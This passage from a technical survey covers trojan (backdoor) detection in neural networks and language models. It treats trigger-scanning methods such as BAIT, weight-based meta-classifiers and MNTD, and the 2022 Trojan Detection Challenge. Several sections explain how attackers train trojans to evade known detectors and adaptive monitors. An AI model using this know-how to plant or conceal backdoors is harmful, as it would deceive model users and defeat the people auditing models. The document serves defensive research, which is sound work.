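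BAIT needs only the model's output probabilities, so it can scan a model whose weights are secret. It worked on the three OpenAI models even though the company's interface showed only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. Scan time depends mainly on vocabulary size, because BAIT tries every token as a starting point. A scan took about five minutes for 7-billion-parameter models with 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for the similar-sized Gemma, which has 256,000. The Llama 2 models in TrojAI's April 2024 round had the 32,000-token vocabulary, so a scan fit easily within the 30-minute limit.

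### Filter, search and verify

Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, also look for text that the model produces with suspicious confidence, but without trying the whole vocabulary. They give the suspect model and a clean Llama 2 only the token that marks the start of a text, then compare the two models' probabilities for the next token. They keep the 600 tokens whose probability has risen most in the suspect model and discard the other 98% of the vocabulary. This method requires a clean model for comparison, which is easy to find when the attacker fine-tuned a well-known public model and much harder otherwise.

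In the search stage, the program starts a text with one of the 600 tokens and lets the model continue it. It keeps the result if at least five tokens in a row each have a probability of 0.9 or more. A single starting token was sometimes not enough. For example, the model reproduced the planted trigger "The books have been translated into 64 languages" from "The books", but not from "The" or "books" alone. The program therefore tries each candidate token after each of a few common tokens.

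The model can also produce clean text with high confidence, for instance if it has memorised the text, so the third stage checks the candidates. The program changes a candidate's capitalisation, inserts symbols such as "!" or "*", and counts how often the model still gives the same response. If 40 out of 50 variants lead to the same response, the candidate scores 0.8. The model's score is its highest candidate score. The program also adds phrases such as "Be concise" after the candidate. The paper contradicts itself about this test, since a real trigger should keep working according to one passage and fail according to another.

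The check reduced 93 candidates to 7 in one trojaned model, and 112 to 67 in another. The method ranked all 12 test models of the April 2024 round correctly. A variant that followed 32 possible continuations instead of only the most probable one had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.97, because it found a stable piece of text to which a clean model assigned very high probability.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the same abnormally high and consistent confidence in trojaned language models and call it "sequence lock". BAIT and the method of Bhasin and colleagues both depend on this confidence, so an attack that reduced it would probably make both detectors less effective.

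### Triggers that are neither small nor consistent

Reese and colleagues write that trigger inversion assumes a small and consistent trigger. How small it has to be depends on the size of the masks that the clean classes need. If class 4 in the digit example had needed a mask of 45 instead of 12, its anomaly index would have been 1.3 and the program would have judged the network clean. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that detection failed on a real traffic-sign network once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image. In the face network with 1,283 classes, they could detect triggers that covered up to 39% of the image, because its clean classes needed larger masks.

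A sepia filter defeats Neural Cleanse because the filter changes each pixel according to its original colour, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for one fixed pattern to paste over every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that earlier inversion methods miss such triggers for this reason. Their method, FeatureRE, searches the network's internal activations as well as the image. They observed that the activations a trigger causes lie on a flat surface in the space of possible activations, so they restrict the search to such surfaces. FeatureRE's detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included image-style triggers. A later method, UNICORN, also searches for the transformation that the attacker applied to the image. Both methods show that inversion can handle filters when it is designed to.

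Several triggers for one target class complicate repair more than detection. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class. One run of Neural Cleanse found a single square, which is enough to reject the network. They had to repeat the detection and repair three times to bring the attack success rate of all nine below 5%. Detection is harder when there are several target classes. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes as targets, small masks were no longer unusual and the outlier rule failed, although the search had still recovered every trigger.

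If a trigger works only on images from one class, the program has to search every pair of source and target classes. For 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang, Yao and colleagues detected one such trojan this way in a digit-recognition network, which has only 90 pairs.

A trigger can also be a concept, such as any mention of a certain political topic, or the course a conversation has taken. Reese and colleagues conclude that such triggers and the number of possible inputs make traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models. PICCOLO would work poorly because thousands of different sentences could express the concept without sharing a word. BAIT never searches for the trigger, so it might still work, but only if the target is a fixed text.

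BAIT's weak point is its reliance on a fixed target text. To test it, Shen and colleagues replaced the single target with 10 or 20 paraphrases that all praised the same person. When they poisoned 10% of the training data, the Q-scores were 0.835 and 0.528 and BAIT missed both models, but the attack worked only about half the time. When they poisoned 20%, the attack worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, but BAIT caught both models. In these four models, then, paraphrasing evaded detection only when the trojan was unreliable.

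Some trojans have no short list of target responses, such as twenty paraphrases of one sentence. For example, a trojan may make a model comply with harmful requests in general. Bhasin and colleagues looked at five models of this kind and concluded that their search stage would need significant changes, because the responses vary and no single one is extremely likely. They could test only the final check, on triggers and other harmful strings that people had already found. This check distinguished the planted triggers from the other strings with an AUROC of up to 0.90.

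In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft found that trojaned language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and that existing techniques for extracting training data can recover some of them. Their scanner uses these techniques to search for the trigger, then looks for changes in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the parts that control which earlier tokens influence the next one. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. The approach is well suited to a trigger phrase that recurs in the poisoned data, but a concept that the attacker worded differently in every example would probably be harder to extract.

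## Detectors trained on other networks' weights or outputs

Trigger inversion runs a new search for every model. Another family of detectors do most of their computation in advance, by training a classifier on a collection of models already labelled as clean or trojaned. Each model is one training example. In weight analysis, the classifier uses only the model's parameters, without running the model. Other detectors run the model on a few chosen inputs and classify its outputs. A classifier trained on other networks in either way is called a meta-network.

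A trained weight classifier can screen many models quickly, but it returns only a probability, not a candidate trigger. Reese and colleagues therefore suggest screening models with weight analysis and confirming the suspicious ones with trigger inversion.

### Statistics of each layer

Even a small network can have millions of weights, too many to learn from when the collection holds a few hundred models. The team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) therefore reduced each layer to a short list of statistics:

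- The extremes, mean, median and spread of the weights.
- Norms, which measure the overall size of a weight matrix. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, and the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- Singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions.
- The stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. Singular values of 4, 4 and 4 give a stable rank of 3, while 4, 1 and 1 give 1.125. A value near 1 means that one direction dominates the layer.

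The program passes the statistics for all layers to a classifier such as a random forest, which is a set of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data. Each tree classifies a model through a series of threshold tests, such as whether the largest weight in the third layer is above 0.8. The share of trees that label the model "trojaned" can serve as its score.

A trojaned network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weights might be larger overall. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, tested this on image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. The average weight norms of clean and trojaned models overlapped almost completely, and a threshold on the average did no better than guessing. But a random forest given each layer's weight norm separately classified 64% of models correctly,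 so the norms contain some information about the trojan. The researchers say they have no strong explanation for this.

ICSI's longer list of statistics did much better in most of TrojAI's rounds 12 to 18:

| Round | Task of the models | AUROC | Cross-entropy | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | PDF malware | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
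| 14 | Game, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16 | Game, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
| 17 | Malware, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18 | Malware, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The PDF models were very small, with two to seven layers, and took 135 numbers per document, such as its page count. A trigger set between 3 and 30 of the most influential numbers to their most common or rarest values. Object detectors are much larger, and ICSI spent most of the 34 hours computing extra features and singular values for them, but the result was mediocre. In the third malware round, the cross-entropy was worse than the 0.69 from guessing, because the classifier was confidently wrong about some models.

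### Individual weights and a reference model

Huster and colleagues tried using the weights themselves as features. Their detector is a logistic regression, which multiplies each weight by a learned coefficient and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c · θ + b))

Here θ is the list of the model's weights, c is the list of coefficients, and b is a constant. The method works if a flat boundary in the space of possible weights can separate most trojaned models from most clean ones.

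The program first has to discard nearly all the weights. It trains a separate classifier on each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix) and keeps the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on models not used in training. Within these tensors, it calculates how well each weight alone separates trojaned models from clean ones, measured by AUROC, and keeps the 1,000 weights whose AUROCs are furthest from 0.5. A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because a classifier can give it a negative coefficient.

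Choosing tensors first keeps a very large tensor from crowding out a small, informative one. It also reduces the number of weights that appear informative by chance. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models, a weight unrelated to trojans will rarely have an AUROC far from 0.5. But among 20 million such weights, about as many as in a language model's token embedding table, the highest AUROC would be roughly 0.9.

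If an attacker fine-tuned a known public model, the defender can subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes. For example, a weight of 0.8300 in the public model and 0.8312 in the suspect one gives a difference of 0.0012. Subtraction alone doesn't make clean and trojaned models easier to separate, because it shifts every model by the same amount. Huster and colleagues therefore also normalise, dividing each tensor by its standard deviation so that models with large and small changes become comparable.

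Adding the reference model raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.96 in a round on object detection and from 0.90 to 0.97 in one on question answering. It made no difference in the two game rounds, whose models started from random weights and had no common source. With the reference model, the detector was best or joint best in three of the six rounds the team entered. The team used the same method in every round, while its competitors generally tailored theirs to each one. The method failed completely in round 13, where the hidden models differed from the training models.

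The method needs about 50 labelled models of the same architecture. An earlier language round had 210 training models, but they covered nine combinations of task and architecture, which left about 23 for each classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. After NIST released the round's test models, the team added them, and the average AUROC on the holdout set was 0.77, with every classifier reaching at least 0.6.

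### Neurons in a different order

A linear classifier assumes that the weight at a given position has the same role in every model. In models trained from scratch this is usually false. Consider a layer with two neurons that feeds one output:

output = v₁ · h(w₁x) + v₂ · h(w₂x)

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output for any input. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and real layers often have hundreds of neurons. Networks that start from different random weights can learn the same features in different positions. An attacker can also shuffle the neurons without affecting the trojan.

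Means, norms and singular values don't depend on the order of the neurons, so the ICSI pipeline does not have this problem. Huster and colleagues solved it for their classifier by sorting the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest, so that the first feature is always the smallest weight and the middle one is the median. The table gives the AUROC with and without sorting.

| Models | Dataset | Unsorted | Sorted |
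|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 NeurIPS challenge | MNIST digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 NeurIPS challenge | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2022 NeurIPS challenge | CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 NeurIPS challenge | GTSRB traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 11, MobileNet | Street scenes | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI round 11, ResNet | Street scenes | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI round 11, vision transformer | Street scenes | 0.98 | 0.81 |

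The challenge's networks started from different random weights, and sorting helped on three of the four datasets. The TrojAI models of each architecture started from the same pre-trained network, so their neurons were already in matching positions and sorting discarded useful information. Huster and colleagues call this loss slight, which fits the detector's overall leaderboard score for the round (0.99 with or without sorting) better than the drops of about 0.2 for two of the architectures.

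Sorting a matrix's entries also destroys patterns that reordering neurons would preserve. A matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) and another with rows (5, 5) and (0, 0) both become 0, 0, 5, 5, even though they have different singular values and no reordering of neurons can turn one into the other.

SRI International's team tried to learn better features with a neural network whose output cannot depend on the order of its inputs. A function of three numbers, expanded to second order, has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the numbers and nine for their products. If order must not matter, many of these have to be equal, which leaves four free coefficients, for a constant, the sum of the numbers, the sum of their squares and the square of their sum. For a weight matrix, the same argument leads to sums of products along rows and columns, and SRI's network stacks several layers of these.

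On the PDF malware models, this network had an AUROC of 0.80 using raw weights, while a related version using histograms of weights and singular values had 0.67. Learning features from the weights helped, but ICSI's list of ordinary statistics reached 0.99 on the same round. The raw-weight version needed too much memory for most other rounds. It could not process ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights on a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory.

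### MNTD and learned queries

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), a method for defenders who can send inputs to a model but cannot see its weights. MNTD also avoids the problem of neuron order, because reordering a model's neurons does not change its outputs.

The defender first trains a collection of small "shadow" models on a little clean data. Xu and colleagues used 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned ones. Since the attacker's trigger is unknown, they gave each trojaned shadow model a random one:

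x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx)

The mask m sets where the trigger goes, t is the trigger's pattern, and α is its transparency. A small mask with α = 0 gives a solid patch. A mask that covers the whole image with α between 0.8 and 0.95 gives a faint blended pattern. The program also picks the target class at random and poisons between 5% and 50% of the data.

MNTD then needs inputs on which clean and trojaned models behave differently. Ordinary images work poorly because a trojaned model gives almost the same outputs on them as a clean one. MNTD starts with ten inputs of random noise, called queries, and feeds them to every shadow model. A model with ten classes returns 100 numbers across the ten queries, and a two-layer neural network learns to predict from these numbers whether the model is trojaned. The prediction error depends smoothly on the query pixels, so gradient descent through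 the shadow models can improve the queries and the classifier together. To test a new model, the defender runs it on the ten finished queries and passes its outputs to the classifier.

In nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and film reviews, MNTD's average AUROC was 0.97 and its lowest was 0.89. On CIFAR-10 photographs, it scored 0.92 on patch triggers and 0.95 on blended ones, even though its shadow models classified only 39% of images correctly, against 61% for the models under test. These tests were fairly favourable to MNTD because the attacker's triggers came from much the same formula as the defender's. On the harder trojans of the 2022 NeurIPS challenge, its AUROC was only 0.63.

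Xu and colleagues also tried training on clean shadow models alone and flagging any model that looked different. This worked almost perfectly for one kind of trojan in the electricity data but no better than chance for film reviews and for blended patterns on digits. They had no explanation for the difference. Labelled trojaned examples evidently accounted for much of the accuracy of the detectors trained on them.

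### The winning entries of 2022

The most successful meta-networks in the 2022 challenge used the networks' weights. According to a brief description by Mazeika and colleagues, the Exness team, which won the detection track, computed simple summary statistics for each layer, joined them into one list per network and trained simple regressors (programs that predict a number) to output the label. This did well on the networks for three of the four datasets.

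The team from Indiana University Bloomington (IUB), which shared first place in the final round, instead gave the raw parameters to a deep time-series classifier. These classifiers usually analyse measurements taken over time, such as a heart trace. They slide short filters along the sequence and learn which local shapes distinguish one group from another. In TrojAI, a team working with IUB used two such classifiers, InceptionTime and ROCKET, on features extracted from the weights. InceptionTime applies filters of several lengths in parallel, while ROCKET applies many random filters and trains only a linear classifier on the results.

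A list of weights has some local structure, even though it has no time order. In an image network, the nine weights of a 3 by 3 filter are usually next to each other in the list, and they stay together when someone reorders the neurons. Reordering may therefore affect a classifier that looks for short patterns anywhere in the list less than one that relies on fixed positions.

The rules forbade both teams from training more trojaned networks to add to the training set, which had 250 networks per dataset, half of them trojaned. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that so few examples were enough, given how many parameters each network has, and concluded that it may be hard to plant a trojan without leaving a large mark on the weights.

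Part of that score may have come from the extra fine-tuning that the organisers gave the trojaned networks. A classifier that detected the fine-tuning would score just as well in the contest but would also flag harmless models fine-tuned in a similar way.

### Larger models and known sources

ICSI found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the spare capacity of large networks, which lets them spread a trojan over many small weight changes, whereas a small network that needs all its weights for its main task has to change some of them noticeably. Huster and colleagues saw a similar pattern in question-answering models, where their detector did better on the simpler architectures, Electra and DistilBERT, than on RoBERTa.

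The explanation is plausible because larger models have more features, so a classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid overfitting. But the models also varied in architecture, and some architectures may show trojans more clearly than others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a similar, later result by Lelle on language models. The AUROC for detecting poisoned LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) from their weights fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

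Reese and colleagues consider models fine-tuned from one public source significantly easier for weight analysis than models trained from scratch, because the detector can examine how the weights changed from the source. The ICSI results show that a common source is not sufficient for accurate detection, and not always necessary. ICSI achieved an AUROC of 0.75 on object detectors built from public pre-trained models, but 0.99 and 0.95 on game-playing models that started from random weights. The game-playing models were small, so size may have mattered more than origin, although the triggers also differed between rounds.

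When the base model is known, the changes made by fine-tuning can reveal part of the trigger. Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in a language model's early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. The raw measurements are of little use because two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens similarly (correlation 0.78). Khilar therefore compares each token's measurement with its average and spread over a few clean fine-tunes of the same base model. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring word was "ledger". The top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary trojaned models, each with about 360 million parameters. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it, and Khilar does not claim that it works much above a billion parameters.

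The experiments also confirm that a difference in training can look like a trojan. An early version of the detector flagged two of six clean test models when their training recipe differed from that of the clean reference models. Scaling all the changes to the same overall size removed both false alarms, and the detector still found every trojaned model.

### A single model with no labelled relatives

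Most of these detectors need dozens or hundreds of labelled models with the same architecture as the suspect model. Someone who has downloaded one unusual model rarely has them. The defender can sometimes train related models, as MNTD does with shadow models and Khilar does with clean fine-tunes. Training 4,096 shadow models is feasible for digit classifiers but not for large language models.

A detector can also compare the parts of one model with each other, as Neural Cleanse does with its masks. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) does this without any input data. The last layer of a classifier has one row of weights per class. It multiplies each row by the features from earlier layers, and the classifier picks the class with the highest total. In many networks these features are never negative. A trojaned classifier has to pick the target class for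 any image that contains the trigger, whatever else the image shows, so training tends to give that class's row unusually large positive weights.

The program adds up each row and applies Dixon's Q-test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest − second largest) / (largest − smallest)

If nine of ten classes have sums ranging from 1.0 to 1.4 and the tenth has 3.0, Q is 1.6/2.0, or 0.8. For ten values, a Q above about 0.47 is significant at the 5% level, so the program reports a trojan and names the tenth class as its target.

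Fields and colleagues tested more than 700 models with six types of trigger and report 100% detection on the datasets that trojan researchers commonly use. But the test requires a trojan that sends every class to one target, and a two-class sentiment classifier has no group of normal rows to compare. Natural variation between rows also differs by architecture, so Reese and colleagues recommend using labelled models to set the threshold when they are available. The final-layer detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) requires labelled models. It compares a suspect model's class scores with the average for clean models, and uses both clean and trojaned examples to set its threshold.

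Reese and colleagues count distillation among the most successful methods for examining a single model on its own. In distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher". The detector trains several students with the suspect model as teacher and uses statistical tests to compare their L1 norms with the teacher's. If the training inputs don't contain the trigger, the students have little chance to learn the trojan, so a trojaned teacher should differ from them more than a clean one would.

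It is hard to tell how large a difference is suspicious. Suppose the L1 norm of one layer is between 980 and 1,020 in five students and 1,150 in the teacher. The gap is much larger than the random variation between students, but the teacher was also trained differently, perhaps with more data or more steps, which could change its norms without any trojan. A clean teacher of the same kind would help settle the question, but the defender does not have one. Training several students of a large language model would also take far longer than the few minutes BAIT needs to scan the model.

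## Trojans built to evade known detectors

Every detector relies on some by-product of planting a trojan, such as a class with an unusually small mask, a reply the model gives with suspiciously high confidence, or odd statistics in one layer. An attacker who knows which by-product a detector measures can try to plant a trojan without it. The 2022 NeurIPS challenge offered prizes for planting such trojans, and then for detecting the ones that had evaded the known detectors.

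A trojan evades a set of detectors if it keeps a high attack success rate (ASR) while no detector in the set ranks trojaned networks above clean ones much more often than chance. The definition requires a high ASR because a trojan that never activates would evade every detector. Evasion depends on which detectors are in the set. A sepia-filter trojan, for example, evades Neural Cleanse but not FeatureRE. An unchanged trojan can also stop being evasive when someone adds a new detector that catches it.

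### The evasion track

Entrants in the evasion track received 200 clean networks that read handwritten digits, along with 200 specifications, each giving a trigger and a target class. They trained one trojaned network for each specification and uploaded all 200 to the organisers' server, which rejected entries with an average ASR below 97%. The server then compared the uploaded networks with 200 clean ones that the entrants had never seen, using three detectors:

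- MNTD, the meta-network that feeds learned queries to a model and classifies its outputs. The server trained it on the uploaded networks themselves, using four fifths of them for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this five times so that it tested every network once.
- A detector based on the network's accuracy.
- A specificity detector, which adds random triggers to ordinary images and averages the network's output probabilities. If the random triggers have no effect, the average for ten digits is about 10% each, with an entropy of 2.30. If they send 40% of the images to one class, the entropy falls to about 1.88, and the network looks suspicious.

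An entry's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors achieved against it, and the lowest score won. An entry therefore had to evade all three detectors to do well.

Attackers who want to evade detection generally try to keep the trojaned network close to clean networks, so that a classifier has few differences to learn from, and to make the trojan respond only to its exact trigger. According to *Tracks*, random triggers quite often set off trojans that lack this precision, which makes them easy for the specificity detector to find.

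Mazeika and colleagues restricted the track to digit classifiers partly to keep entrants from creating harmful trojans in advanced models. They also argued that if serious undetectable trojans are possible, defenders are better off knowing about them.

The winning entries brought the three detectors down to about chance:

| Trojaned networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard trojans | 0.941 |
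| The organisers' evasive trojans | 0.739 |
| Third place: HRI | 0.542 |
| Second place: NJUST | 0.526 |
| First place: Di Tang | 0.493 |

The order of the top three means little. With 200 trojaned and 200 clean networks, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across sets of networks. The highest AUROC among three independent detectors that guess would average about 0.52.

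### Scores below chance

The contest rewarded entrants for pushing detectors' AUROCs as far below 0.5 as they could, a flaw the organisers had not foreseen. A detector with an AUROC of 0.2 still separates clean networks from trojaned ones, but in reverse, ranking the clean network higher in 80% of pairs. A defender who noticed this could multiply all the scores by −1 and get an AUROC of 0.8.

Suppose a detector treats low accuracy as a sign of a trojan. An entrant who makes the trojaned networks more accurate than the clean ones will get a very low AUROC from this detector, but the networks will be just as easy to pick out. Two invented entries show how the flaw could change the result:

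| Entry | MNTD | Accuracy | Specificity | Contest score | Highest AUROC if scores can be inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Entry A wins under the contest's rule, although a defender could detect its networks much more easily than those of entry B.

Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report that all the winning entries still beat the organisers' own evasive trojans after they took it into account. The flaw affected only the accuracy and specificity detectors, which use a fixed rule for what counts as suspicious. MNTD learns from labelled examples which way to rank the networks, so it could have used a difference in either direction between trojaned and clean networks, but it performed at chance on the winning entries. To the organisers' knowledge, no earlier attack had completely evaded MNTD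 when the detector could train on the attacker's own networks.

That is strong evidence of evasion, although MNTD was trained on only 160 trojaned networks each time, compared with 2,048 in Xu and colleagues' experiments. All three detectors also used only the networks' outputs, so entrants had nothing to gain in the contest from hiding traces in the weights.

### New detectors for the same trojans

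The detection track ran alongside the evasion track and used the organisers' own evasive trojans. The organisers divided its 3,000 networks into training, validation and test sets of 1,000, each with equal numbers of patch and blended triggers. Entrants could submit predictions for the validation networks five times a day from July 2022, but could submit predictions for the test networks only five times in total.

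Two days into the contest, the organisers changed the rules because an entrant had found a loophole in the validation networks. *Addition to the competition rules* (mmazeika, 2022), a post on the contest's forum, banned features such as the count that some networks keep of the training batches they have processed. This count could separate fine-tuned networks from others without revealing anything about a trojan. Any feature computed from the trained weights remained legal. The organisers also updated the validation set.

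For the final round, the organisers made 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them trojaned. They had planned to use the method that won the evasion track but instead used NJUST's, which came second. The table gives each detector's AUROC on the test networks, with a dash where a team was not among the top three.

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
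| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| HRI | 0.995 | – |
| QCRI | 0.9996 | – |
| Exness | 0.9998 | 0.997 |
| IUB | – | 1.0 |
| Di Tang | – | 1.0 |

Both test sets had 500 trojaned and 500 clean networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. In the detection track, Neural Cleanse rated the clean network as more likely to be trojaned in about 66,000 pairs, and the Exness detector did so in about 50. In the final round, two entries ranked every pair correctly.

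The results for Neural Cleanse also show that evasion depends on the choice of detectors. In the evasion track, the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors reached on NJUST's networks was 0.526, about the same as guessing. Neural Cleanse, an existing detector that was not one of the three NJUST was asked to evade, scored 0.603 on new networks made with the same method. That is well above chance for 1,000 networks, so Neural Cleanse could still find some of the trojans.

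The known detectors may have looked somewhat weaker than they are. In *Primary Round Concluded*, mmazeika (2022) told an entrant that the organisers had rewritten Neural Cleanse in another framework and adapted ABS to the contest's networks, but had not yet asked the original developers to check either version. Neural Cleanse is also poorly suited to blended patterns, which made up half of the triggers. Better implementations might have narrowed the gap but would hardly have closed it.

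### What the organisers concluded

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan's success against existing detectors is not a strong assurance that it will evade all possible ones. Their argument has three premises:

1. Strong existing detectors did poorly on the contest's trojans. In the final round, two of the three were no better than chance.
2. Within a few months, entrants built detectors that ranked the same networks almost perfectly.
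3. A detector can rank networks correctly only if the networks differ in some way that it can measure. The difference must therefore have been there when the older detectors failed.

The older detectors' failure was therefore poor evidence that the trojans left no trace. This argument is sound, and it needs few examples because it refutes a general assumption. Showing that a trojan is undetectable requires more than testing it against the published detectors.

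The first premise is the weakest, given the doubts about the organisers' implementations, but MNTD's failure in the evasion track supports it independently. The second premise would be doubtful if the winners had exploited a flaw in the datasets. The organisers checked the winning teams' code by hand, and Huster and colleagues later separated the contest's labelled networks fairly well with a quite different classifier. Neither check rules out a difference between the networks that is unrelated to the trojans, such as a trace of extra fine-tuning.

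Both sets of trojans were in small image networks, and their makers had tried to fool detectors that look at outputs. The Exness and IUB teams succeeded by looking at the weights instead, which shows that evading output-based detectors can change the weights substantially. An attacker who also tried to hide those changes might have done better. Defenders will not always find a new detector that works, because some cryptographic constructions provably hide a trojan from any efficient detector.

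### Who moved last

The defenders had the advantage of moving last. Entries for the evasion track closed on 24 October 2022. The organisers released the final-round networks a week later, and the final round ran from 2 to 4 November. The contest had no later round for attackers, so NJUST could not revise its method after seeing the detectors of Exness or IUB.

If the defenders had gone first, the attackers could have trained their networks against the winning detectors, as they had against MNTD, and might again have produced trojans with a detection AUROC of about 0.5. The final round therefore shows that defenders did well when attackers had to finalize their networks first, but it does not settle which side has the advantage overall.

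Outside a competition, either the attacker or the defender may act last. An attacker can download a published detector and adjust a trojaned model until it passes, which gives defenders a reason to keep some detectors secret. But copies of the model that users have already downloaded do not change, so a defender can later scan them with detectors that did not exist when the attacker made the model. A late scan helps anyone who still plans to use the model, but it cannot undo harm the trojan has already caused.

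Defenders in the detection track also had labelled training networks, whose trojans were inserted by the same method as those in the test set. An AUROC of 0.9998 therefore shows that the detector could learn to recognise trojans inserted by that method, but not that it would recognise trojans inserted in another way. The same limitation applies to the results of Huster and colleagues, who trained their classifier on nine tenths of the labelled networks and tested it on the remaining tenth.

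The final round was a harder test in this respect, because the organisers released no labelled networks made with NJUST's method. In *Final Round Dataset*, which announced the data, mmazeika (2022) explained that the organisers wanted to evaluate existing detectors and measure how much a change in the data would hurt them. Under the contest's rules, entrants were expected to use their earlier detectors unmodified. The final round therefore provides some evidence that a detector trained on one method can find trojans inserted with another. The Exness team's AUROC was 0.997 in that round, only slightly below its score in the detection track, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one covers four image datasets.

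The change was small, however. The detection track had included digit classifiers, and the final round drew its triggers and targets as before. According to the announcement, the main difference was the insertion method. A detector that had learned what clean digit classifiers look like could have flagged anything that deviated from them, even with little information about how NJUST planted its trojans.

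The rules on the Trojan Detection Challenge website also allowed entrants to use statistics of the whole unlabelled test set, for instance by clustering its networks or by treating a detector's most confident predictions as labels for further training. Suppose some statistic of the weights lies between 1.0 and 1.2 in half of the networks and between 1.5 and 1.7 in the other half. An entrant who knows that half are trojaned can guess that one group is trojaned and the other clean, and then only has to work out which is which. Someone with a single downloaded model could not do this, because they would have no other networks to compare it with. Mazeika and colleagues do not mention this technique in their account of the winning methods, but since the rules allowed it, it could explain part of those methods' success.

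Di Tang, who had also won the evasion track, achieved one of the two perfect scores. The organisers had planned to use Tang's trojans, in which case he would have been detecting networks made with his own method and the rules would have excluded him from the prizes. They used NJUST's trojans instead, so he had no such inside knowledge, though building evasive digit classifiers for the evasion track had presumably taught him something about the traces they leave.

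### The Android round

TrojAI's organisers also used a known detector to make a contest difficult in a November 2023 round on Android malware. Reese and colleagues trained small networks to classify apps as malware or clean, using a public collection of 5,560 malicious and 123,453 harmless apps gathered between 2010 and 2012. Analysts can describe each app with about 525,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. The networks used a reduced set of these features and reached 99% accuracy.

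Each trigger in this round was a combination of features in the app's manifest, the file that declares the permissions and hardware an app needs. The organisers limited triggers to the manifest because an attacker can easily edit it. The poisoned training examples kept their correct labels, so a search for mislabelled apps would not have found them.

To make the round hard, the organisers tested existing detection methods on models with different kinds of trigger. The best method, a gradient classifier, had an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 on a kind of trigger they call Combined Greedy.

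The overall figure hides most of this weakness. If every kind of trojaned model is compared with the same clean models, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for each kind, weighted by its share of the trojaned models. If Combined Greedy made up a third of them, the detector must have averaged about 0.995 on the rest. Its share cannot have been much larger, or that average would have exceeded 1. The detector was probably almost perfect on most trojans and poor on one kind, but a user who knew only the overall score would have expected it to be fairly good on all of them.

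Unlike the entrants in the evasion track, the TrojAI organisers did not need to train a trojan against the detector, because they could test several kinds of trigger and see which one it handled worst. A real attacker who has a copy of a detector can do the same with little effort. The attacker may still have to give up some effectiveness to evade detection, since Reese and colleagues found that the most effective attacks used two kinds of trigger other than Combined Greedy.

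TrojAI's second malware round was difficult for the gradient classifier, but ICSI's classifier of weight statistics reached an AUROC of 0.99 on it. As in the 2022 detection track, the teams could learn from labelled models from the same round. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes these training models.

### Adaptive attacks since 2025

Researchers now often test their new detectors against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows how the detector works and trains the trojan to evade it. In several recent tests, the attacker could evade detection only by weakening the trojan.

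*SpecGuard* (2026) presents a detector for triggered queries to a deployed language model. Services often speed up a large model by letting a smaller one draft the next few words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. SpecGuard monitors how often the large model accepts these drafts, since a trigger makes a trojaned model's output diverge from the smaller model's predictions. When the attacker trained the trojan to reduce this signal only slightly, the trojan remained fully effective, but the detector still separated triggered from ordinary queries with an AUROC of 0.920. As the attacker pushed detection towards chance, the attack success rate fell to 0.23, then 0.06, then zero.

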